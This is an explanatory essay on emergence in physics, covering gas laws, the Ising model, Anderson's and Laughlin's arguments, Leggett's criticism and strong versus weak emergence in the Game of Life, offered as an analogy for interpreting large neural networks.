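# Emergence in physics as an analogy for interpreting large neural networks

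## What do physicists mean by emergence, and what is there to explain in a neural network?

Physicists call a property of a large system emergent when the system follows simple laws that they can state without describing its parts. Temperature, the stiffness of a crystal and the pull of a magnet are all emergent in this sense. The idea interests people who study large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can read every number inside a network but mostly cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

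A gas is the simplest case. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A micro-description, which is an account in terms of a system's smallest parts, would list the position and velocity of every molecule, six numbers per molecule, together with the laws of their collisions. Nobody has written one for a litre of air, and an engineer filling a tank doesn't need one, because pressure, volume and temperature are enough. The gas law pV = NkT relates these three quantities, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) sketches a derivation of the law, which gives each molecule an average kinetic energy proportional to the temperature and calculates the pressure by adding up the momentum that the molecules deliver to each unit area of wall per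 second.

The step from molecular motions to a temperature is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed states with one summary state. This loses some information. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Rizi (2025) measures the loss for temperature by how much the average over N molecules fluctuates, which is a fraction of about 1/√N. That is 10 per cent for a hundred molecules, which makes temperature a poor guide, and less than one part in a hundred billion for the litre of air. Rizi generalises from this and counts a property as emergent when a summary still predicts well after most of the detail has gone. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) requires only that the whole has a property which the parts lack, as a lump of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Rizi's test is more useful for networks, because it is easy to find things that a whole network does and a single unit doesn't,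 but much harder to find a summary that predicts them.

An effective theory is a set of laws that uses only summary variables and predicts a system's behaviour well within some range of conditions. The gas law is an effective theory for dilute gases. In a compressed gas, the size of the molecules and their attraction for one another begin to matter. Johannes van der Waals corrected for both in 1873 with the equation p = NkT/(V − Nb) − a(N/V)², where a and b differ from fluid to fluid. If one measures pressure, temperature and density as fractions of their values at the fluid's critical point, where liquid and vapour stop being distinct, a and b drop out and the same equation applies to most simple fluids. Kadanoff says it isn't very accurate, but Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used it to extrapolate how helium would behave at low temperatures, and learned enough to design the first apparatus that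 liquefied it.

### A magnet and its phase transition

Some systems reorganise altogether when conditions change. A fridge magnet keeps its magnetism up to roughly 450 °C, according to Rizi, and loses it above that. The standard simplified picture of a magnet is the Ising model, a grid with a "spin" at each site that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up, but heat disrupts this alignment. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins, so it is 0 when equal numbers point up and down, and 1 when they all point up.

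To find m, follow one spin. Alone in a magnetic field of strength h, in suitable units, it averages tanh h, a smooth curve that climbs from −1 to 1. In the grid, the field on it comes from its z neighbours, each of which contributes a coupling strength K times its own value, and those values fluctuate. Pierre Weiss ignored the fluctuations and put the average m in place of every neighbour, which makes the field Kzm. Since K is inversely proportional to temperature, one can write Kz as Tc/T, where Tc is a fixed temperature for the material. The result, which UConn's *Mean-field theory of ferromagnetism* (2025), a set of university course notes, derives in this form, is the mean-field equation:

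m = tanh(m Tc/T)

The unknown m appears on both sides because every spin contributes to the field that aligns the others. m = 0 is always a solution. Above Tc it is the only one, because tanh x is less than x for any positive x and Tc/T is less than 1, so the right-hand side is less than m for any positive m. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out negative values. Below Tc the right-hand side starts out steeper than the left and then flattens towards 1, so the two must cross. They cross at m ≈ 0.53 when T is 0.9 Tc, and at m ≈ 0.96 when T is 0.5 Tc. The rise is steep at first, with m already at 0.17 only one per cent below Tc.

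Temperature here is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to cause the change. Magnetisation is the order parameter, which is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. The change at Tc is a phase transition, a change in the system's collective organisation. This transition is continuous because m grows from zero without a jump, whereas the density jumps when water boils.

Strictly speaking, the change is sharp only in an infinite magnet. Kadanoff proves this using the free energy, which determines all the equilibrium properties and is essentially the logarithm of a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of the spins. A finite magnet has finitely many arrangements, so the sum has finitely many terms, each smooth and positive. The sum and its logarithm are therefore smooth, with no kinks or jumps. In simulations, the change gets steeper as the grid grows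 but stays rounded.

The amount of rounding depends on the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to align with one another. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) places the onset of rounding at the temperature where this length is about the size of the system. It also gives an exactly solvable example, a ring of N spins in a magnetic field. The ring's magnetisation is that of an endless chain multiplied by tanh(N/2ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. A ring two correlation lengths around reaches 76 per cent of the infinite value, and one ten correlation lengths around reaches 99.99 per cent. Except extremely close to Tc, an ordinary bar magnet is so many correlation lengths across that nobody would notice the difference between it and an infinite one.

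The mean-field equation misses all this because it does not include N, so it predicts a perfectly sharp transition even for a handful of spins. Kadanoff calls this a grave failure of the theory. The equation also wrongly predicts order in a one-dimensional chain, where heat always breaks the alignment somewhere. Applying it to another finite system, such as a neural network, carries over these errors.

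Emergence does not require a phase transition either. Krakauer (2023), in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, complains that people treat the two as synonyms. The temperature of a gas is a counterexample, because it is emergent but involves no phase transition. A phase transition also need not produce emergence. Boiling is a phase transition, but McKenzie points out that a liquid can become a vapour by a path around the critical point along which every property changes smoothly, and he concludes that liquid and vapour differ only in degree.

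Universality means that systems made of different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour. For example, a fluid approaches its critical point in the same way that a magnet approaches its critical temperature, although the fluid consists of moving molecules and the magnet of spins fixed on a lattice.

### Anderson's argument

The best-known statement of what this means for science is Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson, a theoretical physicist who studied solids, was arguing against colleagues who called only particle physics "fundamental" and regarded the rest as application. He fully accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them.

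His main example starts with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics treats the pyramid and its upside-down twin alike, and the nitrogen slips through the triangle about 30 billion times a second. A state of the molecule that does not change in time must therefore be an equal mixture of both shapes, which has the same symmetry as the laws. Phosphine, twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. In theory phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must also invert, but nobody had observed this at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never turn into their mirror images under normal conditions, and a crystal with an electric polarity would need longer than the age of the universe to reverse it unaided. The equations are equally symmetrical in all these cases, but the larger objects have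 a definite shape or direction that the equations do not single out, and a physicist has to put it into the description to make progress. Anderson calls this broken symmetry. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) later described the new symmetry that such a system takes on as its "emergent property".

Anderson did not accept the magnet as another instance, although it looks like one because +m and −m solve the mean-field equation equally well and a real magnet settles on one of them. McKenzie recounts Anderson's dispute with the physicist Rudolf Peierls over this. One of Anderson's reasons was that even a finite ferromagnet is magnetised at absolute zero, so its order does not depend on the infinite limit.

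Anderson then arranged the sciences in a ladder. The objects of chemistry obey the laws of many-body physics, those of cell biology obey the laws of molecular biology, and so on up to the social sciences, but he argued that no science is merely an applied version of the one below it. Krakauer makes the same point by noting that "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. For example, when a chemist makes sugar in a flask near thermal equilibrium, left-handed and right-handed molecules form in equal numbers, but when a living thing makes it, all the molecules have the same hand. Both batches obey quantum mechanics, but quantum mechanics does not determine which hand organisms use, because that depends on the history of life.

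Anderson's strongest historical evidence is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in certain cold metals, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had every law they needed. The delay shows that the deduction was hard, but it does not show that it is impossible. McKenzie lists a few states of matter that theorists predicted before anyone had seen them, including Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases and topological insulators. He adds that every one of these predictions began from an effective theory, and none from the equations for the atoms of a particular material. This record gives constructionists little support, but it does not settle whether such deductions are possible in principle. Robert Laughlin argued that some large-scale laws cannot be worked out from the microscopic equations. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence, where the deduction is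 possible in principle, from strong emergence, where it is not.

### What a neural network is, and how people study one

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are recomputed for each input. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) describes networks of its day as having trillions of weighted connections.

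A large language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The backpropagation algorithm uses the chain rule to calculate how the penalty would change with each weight, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, and afterwards usually train the network further to follow instructions. They can do all this without knowing how the finished network produces its outputs.

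In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, described a network of 30 to 100 simple neurons whose equations have the same form as those of a disordered magnet called a spin glass. He argued, as Physics Today recounts, that many properties of large systems do not depend on small-scale detail. All materials carry sound, for example, however their atoms interact. His network follows a simple higher-level law. If it starts near a stored memory, it moves to that memory. Hopfield knew this law before he had the network, because he chose the memories first and then set the connections to produce them. Researchers studying a language model start with the network and have to look for the law.

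Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations, usually by finding parts of the network and intervening on them. Researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something in the input or the task, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A researcher who thinks she has found the feature for French can suppress it while the network runs and see whether the output switches to another language. A feature is already a coarse-graining, since it summarizes many activations in one quantity, so mechanistic work isn't confined to the micro-description.

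Behavioural interpretability studies regularities in a network's outputs without examining its internals. A researcher might give a model thousands of multiplication problems and record how its accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. If the curve holds for new problems, it is a small effective theory, but it may reveal very little about the mechanism. Agreement at the large scale is weak evidence about the parts, as an example from physics shows. McKenzie notes that a model which treats water molecules as rigid bodies carrying point charges can reproduce the phase diagram of water, sometimes in impressive detail, although real molecules are very different.

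A neural network's weights, with the arithmetic that connects them, correspond to the known microscopic equations in physics. Its activations on a given input correspond to the positions and velocities of molecules. During training, the weights change, and the training algorithm supplies the equations for how they change. The analogy lacks counterparts to pressure and temperature. The physicist William Bialek, quoted in Physics Today, asks of networks, "what's the order parameter, and what is it that's emerged?"

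The two cases also differ in what can be calculated. Nobody can follow 10²² molecules one by one, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a network and see what it does. Researchers lack a shorter description they could use to predict its behavior before running it. The questions are whether useful laws exist with far fewer variables than there are weights, over what range of conditions they would hold, and how to find them.

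## What did Laughlin claim about emergence in matter?

Robert Laughlin, a theoretical physicist at Stanford who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, has argued that some of the most reliable laws of bulk matter do not follow from the laws of its atoms, and that physicists can discover them only by experiment. If something similar holds for neural networks, studying a complete list of the weights may be a poor way to find the laws of a network's behaviour.

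In 2000 Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything*, started from an equation that physicists already have, the Schrödinger equation for electrons and atomic nuclei. Apart from Planck's constant h, which sets the scale of quantum effects, its content is an expression for the energy:

H = Σ pᵢ²/2mᵢ + Σ qᵢqⱼ/rᵢⱼ

The sum on the left adds the energy of motion of every particle, from its momentum p and mass m. The sum on the right adds the electrical energy of every pair, from their charges q and the distance r between them. The equation covers air, water, rocks and people. It omits gravity, nuclear reactions and light, though physicists can easily add light. They trust the equation because they have solved it accurately for single atoms and small molecules, and the answers match experiment in minute detail.

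The equation cannot be solved accurately for more than about ten particles. Its unknown is the wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the particles. If a box is divided into N = 1,000 cells, ten along each side, the wavefunction of one particle consists of 1,000 numbers. Two particles require a number for every pair of cells, or a million, and k particles require Nᵏ. Ten particles therefore require 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, a trillion ten-terabyte drives would hold less than a millionth of them, and an eleventh particle would multiply the total by another thousand. The classical description of a gas requires only sixty numbers for ten molecules.

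Laughlin and Pines say that no computer will ever break this barrier. Their count applies to an ordinary computer that stores the whole wavefunction. A quantum computer could in principle hold the same state in about 100 quantum bits, ten per particle, although preparing that state is a separate and sometimes very hard problem. A trained network has no such barrier, because the computation needed to run it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

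Physicists can still use approximate calculations to explain the size of atoms, the strength of chemical bonds and the transparency of some solids. Laughlin and Pines accept this but regard the methods as an art that depends on experimental guidance and is least reliable where nobody has data yet. The failures they list include the phase diagram of liquid helium-3 and the behaviour of the cuprates, copper-oxide materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Predictions have improved only partly since then. McKenzie reports that even for superconductors that theorists understand well, calculated transition temperatures often differ from the measured ones by around 50 per cent and vary with the choice of approximation.

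### The argument from exactness

A hard calculation might still be possible in principle, so Laughlin and Pines need a further argument. They point to measurements on bulk samples that give certain constants of nature very precisely, even though the samples contain enormous numbers of atoms and many impurities.

One of these constants is the flux quantum, hc/2e, where c is the speed of light and e the charge of the electron. Magnetic flux is, roughly, the strength of a magnetic field times the area it passes through. The flux through a superconducting ring comes only in whole multiples of hc/2e, regardless of the metal or the size of the ring. Laughlin and Pines favour symmetry breaking as the explanation. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and all the pairs share a single wave. The wave has a phase, which is like the angle of a clock hand. The equations are the same for every angle,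 but the superconductor settles on one, much as a crystal settles in one place. The phase can change around the ring, but it must return to its starting angle after a full circuit, so it makes a whole number of turns. Each turn corresponds to one flux quantum, and the 2e is the charge of a pair. An impurity can bend the wave, but it can't make the number of turns fractional.

The other famous case is the quantum Hall effect. An experimenter sends a current along a thin, very cold sheet of electrons in a strong magnetic field and measures the voltage across the sheet. The current divided by this voltage normally varies smoothly with the field, but here it stays on plateaus at whole multiples of e²/h, which is about 1/25,813 of an ampere per volt. The plateaus are flat because impurities trap many of the electrons, an effect called localisation, and a perfectly clean sheet would have no plateaus.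 Trapped electrons carry no current across the sheet, so a small change in the field changes how many electrons are trapped but not the current.

According to McKenzie, Hall samples agree to better than one part in ten million, whether the sheet is in silicon or gallium arsenide. In 1990 the quantum Hall effect became the basis of the international standard for electrical resistance.

Laughlin and Pines reason that any feasible calculation for a real sample is approximate, and that "exact results cannot be predicted by approximate calculations". They therefore attribute the exactness to "higher organizing principles", which are symmetry breaking in the superconductor and localisation in the Hall sheet. They say these effects would persist if the underlying equation changed. If the electron's charge were doubled, for instance, the flux quantum would be half as large but would still equal hc/2e.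 They conclude that no deductive link exists between the atoms and these effects, and complain that many professional physicists prefer to believe that one exists but has not been found.

That conclusion is too strong. The argument rules out a numerical approximation for a particular sample, but not a proof that covers every sample of a given kind. Similarly, someone who estimates that a rope goes 2.9 times round a post, and knows that its ends meet, can conclude that it makes exactly three turns. Such a proof needs a premise, for example that the electrons have paired up and share one wave, and in practice physicists got that premise from experiments. The real dispute is whether they could have derived it from the equation alone.

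Physicists have now worked out much of the derivation of ordinary superconductivity from atoms. McKenzie describes a hierarchy of effective theories, with the most detailed at the bottom. Near the bottom is the theory that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer (BCS) completed in 1957, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Lev Gorkov derived the Ginzburg–Landau theory from BCS theory. Ginzburg–Landau theory describes a superconductor by an order parameter alone, and it yields the still simpler equations of the London brothers. Physicists developed these theories in the reverse order, starting with the Londons' equations and ending with BCS. Even the lowest level of the hierarchy is a simplification that treats the electrons as a uniform fluid. Laughlin and Pines allow that in some cases one can at least see how to derive a material's behavior from its atoms. They base their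 stronger claim on the cuprates, certain metals with very heavy electrons, and superfluid helium-3.

### Protectorates and the locked room

Laughlin and Pines use "protectorate" for a stable state of matter whose low-energy behaviour (its response to slow, gentle disturbances) depends only on an organising principle. Their simplest example is a crystal, where this behaviour is sound.

A crystal has to sit somewhere, but the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so sliding the whole crystal sideways takes no energy. In a long ripple, each atom shifts by almost the same amount as its neighbours, which is nearly the same as sliding the whole crystal and so takes very little energy. The crystal's stiffness pulls the ripple back and inertia carries it past the resting position, which produces a wave. A sideways wave travels at the speed √(G/ρ), where G is the stiffness against shearing and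 ρ is the density. This argument holds for any kind of atom, so every crystal carries sound. The atoms matter only through a few constants, such as G and ρ. Protection therefore fixes the form of the law but not the values of these constants, which physicists usually have to measure.

This independence also makes it hard to learn about the atoms from large-scale behaviour. Two crystals with different atoms but the same stiffness and density carry long-wavelength sound in exactly the same way, so a physicist who measures their acoustics learns little about their atomic structure. To see the atoms, she needs a probe such as X-rays, with a wavelength close to the distance between them. A network with protected behaviour would present the same difficulty. Its outputs would follow dependable rules, but an observer could infer very little about the weights from the outputs, and many of the weights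 could be changed without affecting the rules.

Laughlin and Pines count superfluids, magnets and ordinary metals as protectorates too. Their classical examples include ball bearings that settle into a regular pattern in a shallow bowl and the vortices shed by an aeroplane wing. They also speculate that empty space might be a protectorate. The known laws of particle physics would then be the low-energy behaviour of something else, and no low-energy experiment could show what it was.

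Their best-known claim is that someone locked in a room with the equation for a system could not work out its emergent rules without experiments and a back-and-forth between experiment and theory. History mostly supports this, but McKenzie describes one of the few exceptions, the topological insulator, which conducts electricity only at its edges. In 1988 Duncan Haldane described a model of electrons on a honeycomb lattice that showed an unusual quantum Hall effect, and he remarked that nobody was likely to realise it directly. Few people took notice until 2005, when Charles Kane and Eugene Mele proposed a related state for graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. The magnetic interaction they relied on turned out to be far too weak in real graphene. Other theorists then proposed thin layers of mercury telluride, and experimenters found the new state there.

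So theory did precede experiment here, but Haldane began with a toy model that left out nearly everything about real materials, and he already knew about the quantum Hall effect from experiments. Physicists also have no general method for making such predictions. In many materials the electrons interact strongly, but their collective disturbances act like almost independent particles, called quasiparticles, which make the material easier to analyze. McKenzie lists as open questions whether every realistic system has quasiparticles and whether any method could find them from the equation alone.

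A researcher with a network's weights is better off than the prisoner in the locked room, because she can experiment inside the room by altering a weight and running the network again. The claim is no reason for her to give up on finding rules, but it suggests that she will need to run experiments as well as read the weights. Some practical advice in Laughlin and Pines might also help her. Physicists usually found an organising principle in a limiting case where competing effects were absent. The laws of quantum mechanics hold just as well in methane as in hydrogen, but physicists could see them in hydrogen. Physicists also had to learn to set aside flawless experiments that revealed only the peculiarities of one sample.

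### Are there organising principles at intermediate sizes?

*The Middle Way* (Laughlin, Pines and colleagues, 2000), a companion paper, deals with systems too large to solve atom by atom and too small to count as bulk matter. It links protection to renormalisation, a procedure that removes fine detail step by step and tracks how the laws for what remains change. A stable fixed point is a set of laws that further steps do not change and that slightly different laws approach as the steps are repeated. Systems with different atoms can therefore end up with the same large-scale behaviour. However, the mathematics usually assumes an almost infinite number of particles, and the experiments that revealed the principles worked only at long wavelengths. It was an open question whether anything similar protects a system of a few thousand atoms.

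Proteins are their main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its possible shapes can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents energy. For a random chain the landscape is rugged, with many separate valleys of similar depth, because the interactions between its parts favour conflicting shapes. The same conflict arises among three spins on a triangle if the interactions favour opposite directions for every pair, since at least one pair can't be opposite. In natural proteins nearly all the interactions favour the same shape, so the landscape is a funnel and the chain can reach the bottom by many routes. Such sequences are exponentially rare among all possible sequences.

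Laughlin and colleagues see signs of protection in proteins. Sequences that look almost unrelated fold into the shape of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The average properties of half-folded chains depend only weakly on the sequence. A single individual can carry slightly different versions of an enzyme, all of which work. But Laughlin and colleagues also raise the possibility, without settling it, that evolution might produce the same robustness with no organising principle, because a creature whose proteins failed at every small mutation would not survive long. In *Mesoscopic Protection*, a lecture from the same year, Laughlin (2000) says that proteins have too few particles for the principles that protect solids to apply.

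A trained network resembles a protein more than a crystal. Proteins and trained networks are both finite, and both result from a long search through possibilities that mostly do not work. If a trained network keeps its behaviour when someone disturbs its weights, the search may be the reason, and an interpreter would have to rule that out before attributing the stability to a law of large numbers.

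The paper also argued that computer modelling could not get from a protein's sequence to its structure and function unless organising principles made the calculation predictive. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has since become very good at predicting structure from sequence. It learned from experimentally measured structures rather than deducing them from the equation for atoms. McKenzie mentions doubts about how much AlphaFold has learned of the energy landscape, as opposed to memorising structures. Its success would be some evidence for an organising principle only if it has learned the landscape.

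The other case is glass, whose atoms have no regular order. Glasses also age, meaning their structure slowly rearranges while X-ray measurements show no significant change. Near absolute zero, the heat capacity of every glassy solid rises in proportion to temperature, whatever its chemistry, whereas in a crystalline insulator it rises as the cube of temperature. This independence from chemistry looks like protection. Theorists attribute the behaviour to something inside the glass that tunnels between two arrangements, but nobody had convincingly identified what was tunnelling. Laughlin and colleagues admit that they do not know the answer to the general question.

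### A Different Universe and its critics

Laughlin (2005) made the argument much more ambitious in *A Different Universe*, a book for general readers. He claimed that science had passed from an Age of Reductionism to an Age of Emergence. He also reversed the usual order of explanation, arguing that physical laws result from collective behaviour rather than the other way round. Close reports in *Me and My Breakfast Cereal* that this includes even Newton's laws of motion. According to McKenzie, Laughlin also argues that exact emergent properties, such as the flux quantum, are more fundamental than the microscopic theories beneath them.

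Reviewers of *A Different Universe* (2005) liked the writing more than the thesis. Physics World's *Engaging view of emergence* holds that reductionism and emergence are complementary, and it disputes several of the book's statements. For example, Laughlin states that the laws of electron motion give rise to the laws of thermodynamics, and the reviewer replies that thermodynamics also applies to black holes. The correction is fair, but it supports Laughlin's broader point that large-scale laws do not depend on the parts. CERN Courier's reviewer praises the passages on precise measurement but regrets that "not much physics really gets reinvented".

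The most searching criticism came from Anthony Leggett, who had won a Nobel Prize in 2003 for the theory of superfluid helium-3, one of the systems in which Laughlin and Pines saw no remaining link to the atoms. The history of that discovery favours Laughlin and Pines on one point. McKenzie's obituary *Tony Leggett (1938-2026)* (2026) says that Douglas Osheroff, a graduate student at Cornell, came across the transition in 1972 at about two thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. He and his supervisors took it for magnetic ordering in solid helium, but Leggett argued that the liquid had become a superfluid.

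In his review of Laughlin's *A Different Universe* (2005), which Physics Today printed under the headline *Emergence Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Leggett doubts that one in a hundred of Laughlin's colleagues could write as well, and he calls the chapter on measurement excellent. He also lists mistakes. The book gives the lifetime of a free neutron as about a minute, when it is nearer fifteen. Its one-page dismissal of quantum computing gives him little confidence that Laughlin understood the algorithms or the error correction. He also calls "totally incoherent" the book's solution to the quantum measurement problem, which is the puzzle of how a definite result arises from a mixture of possibilities.

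Leggett also finds the book less radical than Laughlin claims. In the preface, Laughlin endorses the reductionist view that dividing things into smaller parts will clarify them, and he says all physicists agree. Leggett replies that some respected theorists, including John Bell, were willing to consider that this view might be false. Laughlin also suggests that space and time are collective effects. This would be revolutionary if experiments confirmed it, but Leggett thinks it is no closer to being tested than the string theories Laughlin mocks.

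He concedes a good deal about ordinary matter. He accepts that nobody can deduce the behaviour of any interesting large system purely from microscopic principles, and that the models of condensed matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids, are in some sense autonomous. He agrees that some universal behaviour may come from collective interactions whatever the parts are. He also agrees that large samples can give quantities such as the flux quantum more accurately than microscopic ones, which he explains by the law of large numbers, sometimes with help from topology, the mathematics of things like the number of turns in a loop. He calls all these points "valid and important", but physicists had been making them long before emergence became a buzzword.

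Leggett then asks what the new principle adds in the case of superconductivity, one of Laughlin's main examples. Laughlin's organising principle is symmetry breaking, the idea that a superconductor selects one phase from many equivalent ones. Leggett calls both the symmetry breaking and the many equivalent solutions myths. He prefers a postulate from C. N. Yang, that a macroscopic number of electron pairs occupy the same quantum state. From this one can derive how a superconductor expels magnetic fields and how current crosses a thin barrier between two superconductors, without specifying which phase was selected. The shared state must still match itself after a full circuit of a ring, so both accounts give the same exact flux quantum. Since either principle can explain this number, its exactness does not establish which one is at work.

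Leggett then considers very cold gases of alkali atoms, whose atoms also collect in one quantum state. These gases show similar effects, but in them the effects are plainly the behaviour of single particles on a large scale. One could say that superconductivity is emergent and the gas isn't, which seems arbitrary. Or one could say that the collecting itself is emergent, but then almost any use of the central limit theorem, the rule for how averages of many random quantities behave, would count as emergence too. He concludes that "emergence" is a label for a miscellany of things physicists already understood, and that it is "completely vacuous" as an explanatory or even a heuristic principle.

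### What the concept does in physics

This objection is partly right. McKenzie's definition requires only a property that the parts lack, so the superconductor and the cold gas both meet it, and so does temperature, although it comes from an average. The definition does exclude mass and volume, which merely add up. McKenzie separates this novelty from a dozen other characteristics that people associate with emergence, including unpredictability, universality and sudden change. He says that nobody has shown any of them to be necessary or sufficient for it. Calling a property emergent in his sense classifies it without explaining it.

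McKenzie values the concept of emergence because it prompts physicists to look for a scale between the parts and the whole at which new, weakly interacting units appear. A superconductor has two such lengths, both usually much larger than the distance between atoms. The coherence length is about the size of an electron pair, and the penetration depth is how far a magnetic field reaches into the surface. Their ratio determines whether a strong field can enter the material as a regular array of tiny whirlpools of current. Physicists can work this out without knowing the material's chemistry. Ideas developed at this scale can also be used in other fields. Light inside a superconductor acts as though it had mass, and McKenzie notes that this idea was central to steps Yoichiro Nambu and Steven Weinberg took towards the modern theory of elementary particles.

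These successes are real, but each depended on something more specific than emergence, such as an order parameter, a length or a broken symmetry. Leggett's criticism therefore applies to the word "emergence" but not to the concepts physicists group under it. The same standard is reasonable for networks. Calling an ability emergent explains nothing until someone identifies a summary quantity that changes and says why it changes.

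Leggett's own description of his subject is closer to Laughlin's than his review suggests. McKenzie's *A Myth about Condensed Matter Physics?* (2021) quotes from Leggett's book *The Problems of Physics*, first published in 1987. Leggett calls deducing large-scale behaviour from the atoms an almost certainly hopeless goal, and he compares the physicist's work to making maps. The important advances, in his view, are new concepts at the intermediate or large scale that are compatible with what physicists know about the atoms but do not logically depend on it. McKenzie comments that this is emergence, while acknowledging that Leggett dislikes how people use the word. McKenzie is less favourable to protectorates, which he groups in the survey with self-organised criticality and catastrophe theory as organising principles that people have promoted but that remain contentious.

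## How do strong and weak emergence differ?

When Laughlin says that nobody can deduce a law of bulk matter from the equation for its atoms, he could mean that the calculation is too long, that nobody would find the law without experiments, or that the law would not follow even from a perfect calculation. Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence mainly by whether the last of these is true.

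Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the low level. He calls it weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. A phenomenon can be very unexpected and still deducible, as in his example of a pattern called a glider.

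### A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised, takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every tick of a clock all the cells update together. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Here are four ticks in the life of a glider, with # for a live cell:

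```
start    tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Two cells die and two come alive at each tick. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. If nothing gets in its way, it repeats this cycle forever, moving diagonally across the grid.

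The rules do not mention movement, and no cell ever moves, so few people who read them would foresee a glider. Anyone can check the pictures by counting neighbours. The top cell at the start has one live neighbour, so it dies, and the empty cell below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it comes alive. The glider can be deduced from the rules and the starting pattern, so it is weakly but not strongly emergent. Unlike the deduction, which was available all along, the surprise depends on who is looking and wears off. In a 1990 note that he attached to the paper, Chalmers accepts that this makes weak emergence "a psychological property."

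### The strong notion, from Broad to Chalmers

Strong emergence is the older idea. Its most developed early version is in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) by the British philosopher C. D. Broad, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Broad called a characteristic property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other wholes. He thought the same parts in the same arrangement always produce the property, but that the law connecting the arrangement to the property is "unique and ultimate", so science has to add it to the laws of the parts. He called such laws trans-ordinal because they connect different levels of nature. Support for the view faded soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to connect levels that the emergentists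 had treated as separate.

Chalmers keeps this structure. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it depends on low-level facts through a law of nature but nobody could deduce it from those facts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without experience seems to make sense. If he is right, physics needs extra basic laws that link brains to experiences.

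He sees no other clear case. Even if the laws of chemistry do not follow from the laws of atoms, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out where the molecules were. He also describes an intermediate possibility, in which the low-level laws and the starting state don't determine what happens next, because additional laws apply in certain large configurations. He finds this coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. He thinks it is most likely to occur in quantum measurement.

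### Derivable, but only by simulation

*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) defines weak emergence in a way that doesn't depend on who is surprised. The definition is for systems like the Game of Life, in which the states of the parts and the rules for updating them determine everything else. Anyone who knows those facts can derive the future by simulating every part at every step. Sometimes a short-cut, such as a formula, gives the answer without simulation. Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it is a kind of property that the parts cannot have and one can derive it from the facts about the parts "but only by simulation".

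Two of his examples show the difference. In a variant of the Game of Life he calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has at least one live neighbour, and live cells never die. A single live cell therefore grows into a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t ticks, so anyone can calculate that it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million ticks without running the game. In the ordinary game, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out gliders and debris in all directions. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever, and found that it stops growing after 1,103 ticks.

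Under this definition, weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on facts about an observer. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino, Bedau would say that its halt had never been weakly emergent and that people had been mistaken about it. Computing power makes no difference either, because even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed, which would seem to answer instantly, would still have to go through all 1,103 steps.

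By this standard a lone glider is a poor example of weak emergence. Simulating four ticks shows that its shape repeats one cell along the diagonal, so we can work out that it will have moved n cells after 4n ticks without simulating the rest. Chalmers's and Bedau's definitions therefore cover different cases. The glider is unexpected but easy to derive once someone has noticed it, while the fate of the R pentomino is laborious to derive even when it is familiar.

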